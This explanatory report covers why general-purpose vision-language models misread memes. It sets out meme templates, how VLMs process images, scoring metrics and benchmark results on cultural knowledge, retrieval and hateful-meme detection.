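# Why general-purpose vision-language models misread memes, and how task-specific fine-tuning changes their performance

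## What does a meme ask of its reader, and how does a vision-language model read one?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about charts, and platforms can use them to screen users' posts. Memes are common in those posts and hard to screen. A general-purpose VLM, used as its developer released it, can often describe a meme's picture correctly and copy out the words on it, but still miss what the poster meant. To see why, it helps to know what a person must do to understand a meme and what happens inside a VLM when it receives one.

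### Memes and templates

A meme, in the sense relevant to VLMs, is an image, usually with text on it, that people copy and vary, and whose meaning relies on references its audience shares. Communication scholars define the term more broadly. Shifman (2013), in *Memes in a Digital World*, analysed memes by content, form and stance (roughly, an item's ideas, its construction and its maker's attitude) and applied the scheme to a video. Shifman's 2014 definition, which Diggit Magazine reproduces, treats a meme as a group of digital items that share features of these kinds, whose makers knew of the other items, and which many users circulated, imitated or transformed. By that definition, a single picture is only one member of a meme. Computer scientists mostly use the word for the single picture, which is convenient when the task is to label pictures one at a time but makes it easy to forget the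 group.

Many images in meme datasets seem to lack a memetic element, meaning something in common with related memes. Hazman, McKeever and Griffith (2025), in *What Makes a Meme a Meme?*, looked for one in random samples from seven leading meme classification datasets and found none in 50.4% of the samples. A score on such a dataset therefore partly measures how well a model handles captioned pictures in general.

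Often the shared element is a template, a reused picture or layout with a conventional meaning that each new meme adapts. In *A Template Is All You Meme*, Bates, Christensen and colleagues (2023) collected 5,220 templates and nearly 50,000 examples from Know Your Meme, a website whose users document the origins and uses of memes. They warn that a viewer who does not know the template may not understand the meme. Recognizing the picture is not enough either, because its conventional meaning can change. One popular version of the cartoon character Pepe the Frog became a separate template for sorrow or disappointment. In *SemioMeme*, Sherratt, Elayan and Dethlefs note that similar-looking memes can have different meanings and that memes with related meanings may look nothing alike.

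Many memes have no template. When Bates and colleagues inspected the closest matches between their templates and the images in MAMI, a dataset for detecting misogyny, about half of the pairs appeared unrelated.

### One meme, taken apart

In a 1991 episode of the Japanese animated series *The Brave Fighter of Sun Fighbird*, an android in the shape of a young man looks at a butterfly and asks, in the English subtitle, whether it is a pigeon. The still became the meme template *Is This a Pigeon?* According to Bates and colleagues, the man stands for someone who misinterprets whatever the butterfly stands for, because of a particular worldview or a lack of knowledge. Suppose an office worker posts a new version with "office managers" written across the man, "free pizza on Fridays" next to the butterfly, and the subtitle changed to "Is this a pay rise?"

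The visible part makes a short list: a drawn young man, a butterfly in front of him, three bits of text.

The reader must next work out what the picture and text refer to, using knowledge that isn't in the image. The picture refers to a template conventionally used for foolish mistakes. The text refers to the familiar office custom of giving staff a small treat, and to their wages, which have presumably not risen.

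The reader also has to work out what the poster means. The poster attributes the question of whether pizza is a pay rise to managers in order to mock them, and the sincere message is something like "managers act as though pizza made up for low pay, and that is absurd". Much of this meaning depends on the position of the labels. If the poster swapped them, the same words on the same picture would make no sense.

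The last part is a claim about the world that the image does not state, which is that managers offer perks instead of raises. This may hold at some firms but not others, and a survey could test it.

*M-QUEST* (De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski, 2026), a benchmark of questions about memes, uses a finer division of ten dimensions. Text, visual material and the scene they form are the elementary ones. Background knowledge, emotion, overall intent, target community and toxicity are added to these. The remaining two are less obvious. "Analogical mapping" links two entities in the pattern "X is Y", often just because they appear close together, as the pizza label and the butterfly do. "Semiotic projection" concerns the element viewers project themselves onto, which would be hard to find in the pizza meme because the underpaid employee isn't pictured.

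This meme is still an easy one, because someone who had never seen the template could probably get the joke from the labels alone. Many memes are much harder to understand without knowing the template.

### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs have a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two, according to the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026).

The encoder first cuts the image into a grid of patches. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) split an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in all, each 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. Over many layers, it then mixes information between the vectors, so that the vector for a patch of wing can come to reflect the whole butterfly. For their final tests, they doubled the width and height of the images,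 which gave 1,024 patches, because reading text and charts requires fine detail. Reading the small lettering on a meme presumably does too.

A connector passes the result to the language model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a common arrangement, in which a small neural network maps each patch vector separately into the space of vectors that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted patches together with the user's question and processes them just as it processes tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its ordinary input. Some connectors also compress the visual input. The one in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two square of visual features into a single token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

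The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. In symbols, with w₁ to wₙ for the tokens of the answer:

p(w₁, …, wₙ | image, question) = p(w₁ | image, question) × p(w₂ | image, question, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | image, question, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. It uses this same procedure to answer "What does this meme mean?" and "What colour is the butterfly?" The standard design has no separate component for irony or the poster's intent, so any interpretation has to come from this general procedure and what the model learned in training.

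Some recent VLMs train the image encoder from scratch along with the language model, and others have no encoder and feed image patches directly into the language model. Brown and colleagues compared these designs using equal data and computing power. Models with an encoder trained from scratch did as well as those with a pretrained one, but models without an encoder did worse on questions about images. Enlarging the rest of the model did not close that gap, which was widest on text and charts. This is a reason to expect encoder-free models to have some trouble with memes, though the experiment tested visual question answering in general.

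### What pretraining teaches

Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, and its visual data consists largely of images paired with descriptions. General captions made up 64% of the data for *Penguin-VL* (2026), mainly to strengthen the link between image and text. Some descriptions come from the web page around an image. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) mentions the text above and below the image and the alt-text, a short description that web authors add for people who cannot see it. The Qwen team had a model rewrite the raw web text into fuller captions, with more detail on the attributes of objects, the layout and the context. They also added data on well-known entities such as animals, landmarks and foods, and sampled the prominent ones more heavily.

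A model that learns from this material gets very good at describing what is in a picture. For the pizza meme, "a cartoon man gestures at a butterfly, with text about managers and pizza" is an accurate and complete caption, so training that rewards description would not correct it. The model has to learn interpretation elsewhere, chiefly from the vast amount of ordinary text its language model was trained on, some of which discusses memes. This can work. Deng, Belongie and Christensen (2025), in *Large Vision-Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Data Annotation of Memes*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o recalled related background when they simply asked it to interpret a meme first.

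Deng and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of caption with a meme whose literal caption is "colored trashcans". Its meaning is that the poster's teammates in a video game are bad players with fancy character outfits. The researchers also roughly measured the difference. They had GPT-4o write both kinds of caption for memes on 50 popular templates, then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to match captions with memes. CLIP ranked the correct match first in 69.6% of cases with captions that gave the meaning, but in only 6.9% with literal captions. The literal captions left out the overlaid text and so described the template, which dozens of other memes in the set shared. A description that fits all of those memes can hardly give the meaning of any one of them. Some of the gap, though, is probably due to shared wording, since a caption that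 explains a meme tends to repeat its words, and the overlaid text by itself scored 88.2%.

### Toxicity, bias and implied claims

People who want a machine to interpret memes usually want a judgment from it, and three judgments need keeping apart.

Toxicity is a broad term for hateful, harmful or offensive content. De Giorgis and colleagues, who drew their memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, count abusive, cyberbullying, harmful, hateful, misogynistic and propaganda memes as toxic. Other datasets cover different content (MAMI covers only misogyny), so toxicity scores from two datasets may not measure the same thing.

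Bias is a prejudice or slant that the meme expresses. *IRON-Meme* (Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,110 political memes, breaks it into components that annotators can label: a social identity, a viewpoint (is this group "us" or "them" for the poster?) and a narrative role such as hero, villain, victim or fool. In the pizza meme, office managers are "them" and play the fool, which is a slant, though few people would call it toxic. If the meme named a nationality instead of office managers, the same joke would become an ethnic stereotype. On an index where 1 means full agreement, the three annotators reached 0.794 for viewpoints but only 0.532 for roles, which puts some limit on how well a model can be expected to do.

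An implied claim is a statement about the world that the meme conveys without spelling it out, like the one about perks and raises. Even a friendly meme can imply something false. A meme that suggests garlic cures the flu attacks nobody, so a toxicity filter should let it through, but a fact-checker would want to know about it.

Bias in a meme also differs from model bias, which is a skew in the model's own answers. When Deng and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6, an open VLM, to name the literary device in a meme, it tended to answer "humor", a skew that involves no prejudice against anyone. But biased memes in the training data can cause model bias. In IRON-Meme, 136 of the 140 cases in which women appear as "losers" come from MAMI, whereas women never have that role in memes from a feminist forum on Reddit. A model trained only on the MAMI memes might well come to expect memes to insult women.

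### Scoring the answers

The simplest way to get such judgments from a general-purpose VLM is zero-shot use, in which the user gives the model a meme and an instruction, such as "Is this meme toxic? Answer yes or no", without worked examples or training on the task. Fine-tuning instead trains an existing model further on examples of one task or kind of material. Researchers need scores to compare the two approaches, and the choice of score matters. For example, an invented test might contain 1,000 memes, of which 100 are toxic.

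| | Model flags it | Model passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic memes | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless memes | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, here (60 + 810) / 1,000, or 87%. A program that passed every meme without examining it would score higher, at 90%.

Precision is the share of flagged memes that are truly toxic: 60 of 150, or 40%. Recall is the share of toxic memes that the model flags: 60 of 100, or 60%. A moderator with low precision takes down a lot of harmless jokes, and one with low recall leaves abuse standing. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.48 for the toxic class. The same sum for the harmless class, with "passes it" as the correct answer, gives about 0.93. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.70, and gives the small class as much weight as the large one. The program that passes everything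 gets 0 for the toxic class and a macro-F1 of only 0.47. (De Giorgis and colleagues also report a "macro-average", but theirs averages accuracy over kinds of question.)

All of these measures depend on the model's threshold for flagging a meme, but AUROC does not. It uses a toxicity score for each meme instead of a yes-or-no answer. AUROC is the chance that a random toxic meme scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. The invented test contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the toxic meme scores higher in 72,000 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. A model with a good AUROC can still make poor decisions if its threshold is badly set.

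## Do models lack the subcultural knowledge that memes assume?

Models often lack this knowledge. In 2026 tests on memes from anime, games and similar subcultures, even the best model left out necessary background much more often than it misdescribed the picture. But a model that gets a meme wrong may still know the reference. Some models recall the relevant facts once someone names the character or the meme, which suggests that they had learned the facts but did not recall them from the picture alone.

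### Seeing and knowing, scored separately

*MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 VLMs on 768 Chinese memes from the video platform Bilibili and 485 English memes from Reddit and the meme site ImgFlip, 1,253 in total. Half concern anime, comics or games, and the rest concern daily life, film and television, public life or a mix of several fields. The researchers kept only memes that require cultural knowledge, so the results describe hard cases rather than memes in general.

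One of the Chinese memes shows a bearded man in an ancient official's hat and a modern black suit, smirking and holding up an Oscar. The caption translates as "Zhuge Liang after returning from Zhou Yu's funeral". In the classic novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, Zhuge Liang weeps at the funeral of his rival, Zhou Yu. A popular interpretation is that he was faking his grief, so the joke is that he deserves the award for best actor. One VLM correctly described an ancient official with an Oscar but explained the meme as a comment on political scheming, missing the reference to the funeral scene even though the caption names both men.

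To locate such failures, Wang and colleagues split a full explanation of a meme into four parts. The visual part covers the text and what things look like, without naming them. Identity covers the names of characters and works, so "Zhuge Liang" passes and "a bearded official" fails. Knowledge covers background such as the staged weeping, and reasoning covers how all this produces the joke. Each part has a checklist of one to four yes-or-no items, about 12 per meme. A model passes a part only if it satisfies every item, and succeeds on a meme only if it passes all four parts. Two AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, mark every answer, and an item counts as satisfied only if both accept it.

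The models received only the image and a standard prompt, and had no web access. The table shows the percentage of memes on which selected models passed. The top row comes from two people familiar with online meme culture, who explained 150 of the memes.

| | Success | Visual | Identity | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (150 memes) | 83.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3 | 92.3 | 74.6 | 69.7 | 76.7 |
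| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 72.5 | 58.7 | 55.1 | 60.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 57.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 | 71.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 3.3 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| LLaVA-OV-8B-RL | 0.4 | 18.8 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

All 26 models passed the visual part more often than the knowledge part, with a difference of 22.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. People also did better on the visual part, by 7 points, so the knowledge checklists are probably somewhat harder in themselves. But Gemini came within 5 points of people on the visual part and trailed them by about 20 on identity and knowledge.

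Kimi K2.5, the strongest open model, nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol and tied with Claude Opus 5. Claude described slightly more of the pictures than Kimi but named considerably fewer of the characters and works. By contrast, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model, failed all four parts on 58.7% of memes, so a lack of background knowledge is only one of its problems.

Models that identified the names and knew the background usually understood the joke. In the median model, only 2.2% of answers passed on identity and knowledge but failed on reasoning. Memes that are hard because of irony or layout would presumably give a different result.

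### How far to trust the scores

Success is a harsh measure because a model can know most of what a meme requires and still fail it. With 12.2 items per meme, a model that satisfied each checklist item independently with a probability of 96% would have a success rate of 0.96^12.2, or about 61%, which is roughly Gemini's score. Gemini's true rate per item is probably lower, since real failures tend to cluster. When Wang and colleagues accepted any three of the four parts, Gemini's score rose to 73.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 55.5%, while the ranking of the models hardly changed.

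One annotator wrote all the reference explanations, which is a risk because memes are so open to interpretation. The two people who explained 150 memes had not seen the references. Another person compared their explanations with the references and found a real conflict in only three cases, so the references look sound.

Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the references into checklists, judged the answers and also ranked first. Favouritism in its marking cannot explain its lead, because GPT-5.1, judging alone, also ranked it first and gave it a higher success rate (72.7%) than Gemini gave itself (62.8%). It is harder to rule out that Gemini wrote checklists that suited its own knowledge. On a sample that people also marked, the two models' combined marks agreed with the human marks almost as closely as two people's marks agreed with each other.

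The size of the knowledge gap, however, depends on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro's knowledge score is 23 points below its visual score when Gemini is the only judge, but only 10 points below when GPT-5.1 is. The shortfall in identity varies much less, from 15 points with one judge to 16.5 with the other. The finding that models fail to name what they see is therefore more reliable than the headline figure for missing knowledge.

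The newest models tested were Gemini 3.1 Pro, the GPT-5.6 family and Claude Opus 5. Later models may well do better.

### Why the references are hard to learn

The memes in MemeBench refer to 2,072 distinct entities, mostly characters, works and people, and 86.9% of these occur in only one meme. The most frequent entity occurs in 1.3% of the memes, or about 16. Learning only the most common entities would not prepare a model for the collection, because the top ten cover at most 13% of the memes. Training on half of the memes would not help much with the entities in the other half, most of which would be new. More than a quarter of the memes also draw on two or more source works, and a model that misses one of them can fail to explain the meme correctly.

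A model learns a fact by adjusting its weights slightly each time the fact appears in its training data. A famous fact may appear in thousands of documents, but a catchphrase from a minor game may appear on only a handful of fan pages. To read memes, the model must also link a character's name to its appearance, which it learns mainly from images with the name nearby. It must then recognize the character after someone has cropped it, redrawn it or changed its clothes. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* notes that prominent entities appear often and with good annotations in the data, while most entities are rare. The Qwen team gave extra weight to prominent entities, which presumably does little to help the model learn about the minor game.

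An entity that occurs once in MemeBench is not necessarily obscure, of course. Someone as famous as Zhuge Liang could easily occur only once in a collection of this size. The figure of 86.9% shows how wide the range of references is, and the scores by subject are better evidence that obscurity matters. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 70.6% of the memes about public life but only 23.4% of those about anime, comics and games. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 75.0% to 52.1%. (The public-life group has only 68 memes, so its figures are rough.)

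Gemini's success rate was lower on the Chinese memes (49.9%) than on the English ones (76.7%). Its visual score differed by only 5 points between the two sets, while its identity score differed by 20 and its knowledge score by 22. Anime, comics and games make up a larger share of the Chinese set, so the gap in success rate cannot be attributed to language alone. Within that subject, the gap is smaller, at 47.1% for Chinese and 64.9% for English.

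Among the Qwen3-VL Instruct models, the knowledge score rises with size, from 9.3% at 8 billion parameters to 19.1% at 32 billion and 26.1% at 235 billion. The visual score rises too, so larger models seem to be better at more than recalling facts.

People have the same trouble outside their own culture. In *MemeBridge* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 63 Chinese participants answered multiple-choice questions about American memes and chose the right explanation 58.8% of the time. The human score of 83% on MemeBench comes from people who knew the relevant culture, and a randomly chosen adult would surely do much worse.

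### Looking up what is missing

If missing knowledge causes the failures, supplying it should fix them. Wang and colleagues tried this with Knowledge-Aware Retrieval (KAR), a four-step procedure that looks up relevant material and gives it to the model along with the question.

1. The VLM reads the meme and writes down the overlaid text, a short phrase for the main visual cue, guesses at the names of characters or works with a confidence level for each, and some web queries.
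2. The system compares the text, the cue and the more confident guesses with CultureBase, a database of about 5,000 cultural entities from Know Your Meme and the Chinese encyclopedia Moegirl. It turns each item into a vector and gives every entity the score of its best match. In symbols, score(e) = max over r of g(r) · u(e), where g(r) is the vector for one of the model's clues and u(e) the vector for the entity. It keeps up to five entities that score at least 0.5.
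3. It builds a query from each entity's name and source plus the words "meme origin", combines these with the model's own queries, and runs at most five web searches.
4. The VLM receives the original image and the search results and writes its explanation.

Searching for a character is hard without a name, and the second step is meant to solve this. A caption or a costume may lead to the right entry even when the model's guess is wrong. In the Zhuge Liang case, the procedure found both the character and the funeral episode, and the new answer passed all four parts.

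The researchers compared KAR with a generic search that skips CultureBase but has the same five-query limit, and with a prompt that tells the model to think step by step without searching. The last two columns below give the share of original failures that KAR corrected and the share of original successes that it turned into failures. All figures are percentages.

| | Alone | Step-by-step prompt | Generic search | KAR | Failures repaired | Successes broken |
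|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3 | 60.4 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 26.5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 47.8 | 21.2 | 13.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 | 37.8 | 41.6 | 45.3 | 20.6 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 14.5 | 11.4 | 17.7 | 19.7 | 9.2 | 18.1 |

KAR improved all four models by 3.6 to 7.4 points and beat generic search on each. For Gemini, it corrected about 132 wrong explanations but made about 87 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 45 memes out of 1,253. Identity and knowledge scores, the scores it should improve, rose for every model, but the gains were modest. Gemini's knowledge score rose from 69.7% to 73.8%, still far below the 90% that people reached. The remaining errors may occur because the database lacks the entity, the web pages don't explain the joke, or the model fails to use the information it receives, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

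Retrieval is probably not responsible for most of the answers that changed from right to wrong. The step-by-step prompt gave Gemini no new information, yet it corrected 16.3% of the model's failures and turned 10.5% of its successes into failures. Rewording the prompt and some randomness in the model's output seem to be enough to change many answers, especially when one missed item out of twelve counts as failure.

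Retrieval lowered the visual scores of all four models. Wang and colleagues suspect that search results take the place of visual details in the explanations. Qwen's score fell sharply, by 9.0 points under KAR. Gemini lost 2.5 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi each lost less than half a point, less than they lost with the step-by-step prompt.

That prompt never raised a model's score by more than 0.1 points, and it lowered Qwen's by 3.1 points. This is weak evidence against step-by-step reasoning in general, because the standard prompt already included instructions to analyse the image in steps, starting with visual details, then identities and background, and finally the joke. The comparison shows only that a second, looser instruction of the same kind adds nothing.

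### Learning how to search

Better search methods may bring larger gains. *MemeMind* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with MemeBench's, gave two Qwen3-VL models tools for searching text and images and for cropping pictures. It tested them on 1,000 memes, again mostly from anime, comics and games. With ordinary instructions, the larger model scored 5.7 out of 15 on the non-English memes. The researchers then had an AI system write search guides based on the model's attempts at 100 practice memes. When every attempt at a meme failed, the system worked backwards from the reference answer to build a successful search and drew lessons from it. With the finished guides, the larger model scored 9.3 and the smaller one rose from 3.9 to 8.6, without changes to either model's weights. Another method of improving the instructions raised the larger model's score to 8.6, so most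 of its gain did not depend on this particular technique.

Yang and colleagues describe a three-panel meme with Superman, then Homelander from the series *The Boys*, then a third man. Under the ordinary instructions, the model guessed two actors' names from their faces. When image searches contradicted both guesses, it tried vague queries such as "superpower decay meme Chinese". It never identified the second or third figure, and it explained the meme as a general decline from heroism. With the guides, the model searched each panel separately and treated names as tentative. It also ran a text search for the exact phrase "I don't eat beef", which had appeared alongside the third man. This led it to Cao Shaolin, a character in the 2016 film *Call of Heroes*, and to the intended progression from idealism through corrupt power to senseless violence.

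Some references are too recent for any model to have learned them in training. In *MemeTrace*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 100 memes, many about events of the previous year. Their system, built around GPT-4o, checks a meme against 21,305 Know Your Meme entries, runs a reverse image search for web pages with the same picture, and then searches the web for whatever is still missing. After each step, the model judges whether it has enough evidence. One meme shows a penguin in the Oval Office arguing with Donald Trump about tariffs. On its own, GPT-4o paraphrased the dialogue, but MemeTrace connected the meme to the tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025 on the Heard and McDonald Islands, uninhabited islands where penguins live.

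Two outside raters gave reports on 20 of the memes scores out of 5, without knowing which system wrote them. GPT-4o averaged 3.96 alone, 4.59 with ordinary web search and 4.79 as part of MemeTrace, so ordinary search accounts for about three-quarters of the gain. MemeTrace took 111 seconds and cost about 13 cents per meme, which is cheap for a researcher but slow for a platform with millions of posts. GPT-4o dates from 2024. A newer model would have a better baseline, but it would still lack information about events after its training.

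### Supplying the background directly

Giving the model the background directly is a cleaner test than retrieval, which can fail because the search fails. *MemeCULT-1K* (Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 South Asian memes, split almost equally between Bengali, Hindi and English. Annotators wrote three explanations and a short cultural note for each meme. Thirteen models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini and several small open models, explained the memes with and without the notes.

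The note raised every model's average score. Mean similarity to the human explanations rose from 44.6 to 56.4 out of 100. An AI judge scored nine of the models from 1 to 5, and their average rose from 2.57 to 3.43. Human raters, who scored 100 memes per language, also preferred the answers written with the note. The models generally gained most on Bengali memes, where their answers had been worst. The AI judge's score for GPT-5 Nano on those memes rose from 1.98 to 3.64. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained least in similarity, 1.5 points on average, perhaps because it already had more of the background knowledge.

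Some of this gain is too easy because the notes can contain much of the answer. The note for one cricket meme states that it is about two players, Mushfiqur Rahim and Nurul Hasan Shohan, "making similar cricketing mistakes". One of the reference explanations is that both players break the stump before catching the ball. A model that merely rephrased the note would score well, and the similarity scores suggest that this happened. With notes, the tiny Qwen3-VL-2B reached 67.7 on the English memes, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.4. Human raters, however, gave Qwen3-VL-2B's answers with notes an average of 2.93 across the three languages, against 4.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

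Dipto and colleagues also sorted the errors of two models and checked which ones the note resolved. Gemini 2.5 Pro often recognized that a meme referred to someone but named the wrong person, a mistake that made up 41% of its errors on English memes. Gemma 3 12B, an open model, more often lacked the cultural background, which accounted for 63% of its errors in Bengali. Misreading the picture made up at most 2.2% of either model's errors. Yet the note, which was two or three sentences long, resolved only a minority of errors in most categories. It resolved 9% of Gemma's errors from missing cultural knowledge in English, 22% in Bengali and 19% in Hindi. Some of these percentages are based on small counts.

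Dipto and colleagues judged that 33.9% of the memes in their collection require prior cultural knowledge and 17.1% require recognizing a particular entity. The most common difficulty was having to relate to an everyday situation. MemeBench cannot be used to estimate how common knowledge-dependent memes are, because it left out memes that need no special knowledge.

### Knowledge that the picture fails to bring up

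A model can also have the knowledge and not use it. *AVMeme Exam* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with multiple-choice questions about 1,032 well-known sound and video clips, such as songs, film lines and sound effects. Giving seven open models the name of the meme raised their accuracy by roughly 7 to 17 points. With both sound and picture, Qwen3-Omni, the best of the seven, rose from 57.4% to 67.8%. Telling the models only that the clip was a meme made little difference.

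Jiang and colleagues rightly exclude the meme's name from their main test, because it lets a model recall the answer from text without understanding the clip. But that recall is useful evidence of what models know. A name adds little information about how people use a clip, so the model must have drawn much of the rest from memory. Some of the gain is weaker evidence, since a meme's name may contain the answer, such as a song title or character.

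A model that isn't told a clip's name can sometimes identify it by reasoning for longer. When Gemini 3 Pro was given only the sound, longer reasoning raised its accuracy on world-knowledge questions from 68.8% to 77.9%, sometimes because it worked out which video the clip came from. When it had both sound and picture, longer reasoning did not improve its accuracy on questions about humour and slightly lowered it on questions about how people use a meme.

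The clearest measurement of this problem comes from ordinary images. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning VLMs on 1,257 questions about people, places and things that the questions did not name. On average, 76.3% of the errors began with the model misidentifying the subject. When the researchers replaced the image with the subject's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly.

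They then interrupted the models' reasoning on images they identified correctly only some of the time. Inserting a distinctive detail, such as the keys that mark a figure in a painting as Saint Peter, raised accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for more general description. This matters for memes because VLM pretraining rewards general description, as the previous section explained. A longer description of the bearded man's suit and hat would not by itself lead a model to identify him as Zhuge Liang.

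The 84.9% figure probably does not carry over to obscure memes, because it depends on the model having learned about the subject. Gemma's results in Bengali and Hindi show that a small model may not have done so. A name or a good clue may be enough for a famous character, but for a minor one the model also needs the facts, from a search or further training.

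## Where do models lose the meaning made by text and image together?

The memes in MemeBench depend on cultural knowledge, and models that had this knowledge usually got the joke. Other memes require only common knowledge, yet models misjudge them because their meaning depends on how the text and image fit together. Models miss this meaning when they misread the text, judge the meme by a single word or face, or describe the text and image correctly but don't relate them. Most of the evidence comes from hateful memes, where yes-or-no labels make mistakes easy to count.

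### The skunk and the roses

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset that much of this research still uses. To avoid printing real hate speech, the paper uses a meme that is mean but not hateful to show how text and image make meaning together. "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment, and a picture of a skunk is harmless, but the phrase on the picture is an insult.

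For each hateful meme, annotators looked for benign confounders, which are minimal replacements of the picture or the text that make the meme harmless. For example, roses could replace the skunk, or the text could become "skunks have a very particular smell". The table also includes the combination in which both are replaced.

| | Picture of a skunk | Picture of roses |
|---|---|---|
| "Love the way you smell today" | Mean | Harmless |
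| "Skunks have a very particular smell" | Harmless | Harmless |

A rule that uses only the text must give both memes in the top row the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. A rule that uses only the picture has the same problem with the left column.

A slightly better rule gives the skunk one point and the compliment one point, and flags any meme with two. This works for the table but fails with more memes. Kiela and colleagues also put "look how many people love you" on a picture of a tumbleweed. Let the skunk score s, the tumbleweed w, the smell phrase a and the love phrase b, and flag any meme whose total exceeds a threshold t. To flag both mean memes, the rule needs s + a > t and w + b > t, so the four scores must add up to more than 2t. If the captions are swapped and the new memes count as harmless, the rule also needs s + b ≤ t and w + a ≤ t, so the same four scores must add up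 to at most 2t. No scores can satisfy both conditions, so the skunk's contribution has to depend on the words next to it.

The full dataset has 10,000 memes, which annotators rebuilt from real ones using licensed stock photographs. In the test set, 40% are hateful only when the text and image are read together, 10% are hateful in the text or image alone, 40% are benign confounders and 10% are other harmless memes. A text-only model reached 62.8% accuracy, image-only models reached about 52%, and the best model of the time that used both text and image reached 69.5%. Trained annotators reached 84.7%.

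A middling score on this test does not prove that a model combines text and picture. Only the confounders with a new picture, 20% of the test set, share their text with a hateful meme. A hypothetical text-only rule that flagged exactly the captions used in hateful memes could therefore score 80%.

### Both parts right, the whole wrong

A model that mislabels a meme may have misjudged the image or the text on its own, so researchers need to check each separately. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* with MuPHI, a set of 1,630 generated pictures with text on them. They chose harmful examples that require no special knowledge, and made harmless versions by putting a different phrase on the same picture.

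Six open VLMs explained their verdicts on 96 of these memes, and an AI judge compared the explanations with reference ones. For every model and prompt, at least 87.5% of the explanations described the picture adequately, and the same held for the text. Only 52% to 76% adequately explained what made the combination harmful. In one example, banknotes come out of a small machine under the words "look like a million bucks". A model described the machine and the idiom correctly and called the meme a harmless joke about money, whereas the reference reading is that it refers to counterfeiting. (The model's reading isn't absurd, and some of MuPHI's labels are open to argument.)

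Saha and colleagues then counted how often a model labelled both members of a pair correctly. The best result was 35% on 457 MuPHI pairs and 25% on 1,050 pairs from the Hateful Memes dataset, compared with the 25% expected from guessing each label at random.

GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested on MuPHI, had a zero-shot macro-F1 of 0.81, while the open models ranged from 0.46 to 0.67. It was also the only model that reliably labeled the harmless version in each pair as harmless, so many of the open models' errors were false alarms. GPT-5.5 scored lower, at 0.72, on real memes from the Hateful Memes dataset. MuPHI may be easier because only the text changes within each pair, so a model can't tell the two versions apart from the image alone but could do so from the text alone.

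Asking the open models to describe the picture, then the text, and then their relation raised their macro-F1 on MuPHI by 0.175 on average, so they evidently could do more than their first answers showed. But on the Hateful Memes dataset, the same prompt helped three of the seven models and hurt the other four.

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 8,187 photographs, each paired with a user's remark or request. These pairs are not memes, but they pose a similar problem. One joins a photograph of a rooftop with "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Models classified about 90% of pairs correctly when the picture and the text were each unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when only the combination was unsafe. In 34% of the errors on combined meaning, the model had judged both parts correctly on their own. In the rest, it had already misjudged at least one part.

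### Misreading the text, or relying on it too much

Lettering on memes can be small, distorted or deliberately disguised. Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FBHM* among 25 devices that memes use, including coded slurs, visual metaphors and replies to hate. They made ten versions of each of 500 base memes, changing only the group that the meme is about. Because the device and layout stay the same, a change in a model's answer between versions suggests that the group caused it.

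Researchers sorted the errors of several models and found that the largest cluster of false alarms consisted of harmless memes with distorted lettering. They attribute this to the models failing to read the friendly words while still recognizing the name of the group. This is plausible, and asking the models to copy out the text would test it directly. The models also missed real hate in disguised text, for instance when a meme referred to Black and white people by the web colour codes for black and white.

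Models may also read the text correctly but give it too much weight. *Words or Vision* (2025) reports that VLMs tended to follow the text when it contradicted the picture, which it calls "blind faith in text". Open models did this more than proprietary ones, even when the text was wrong.

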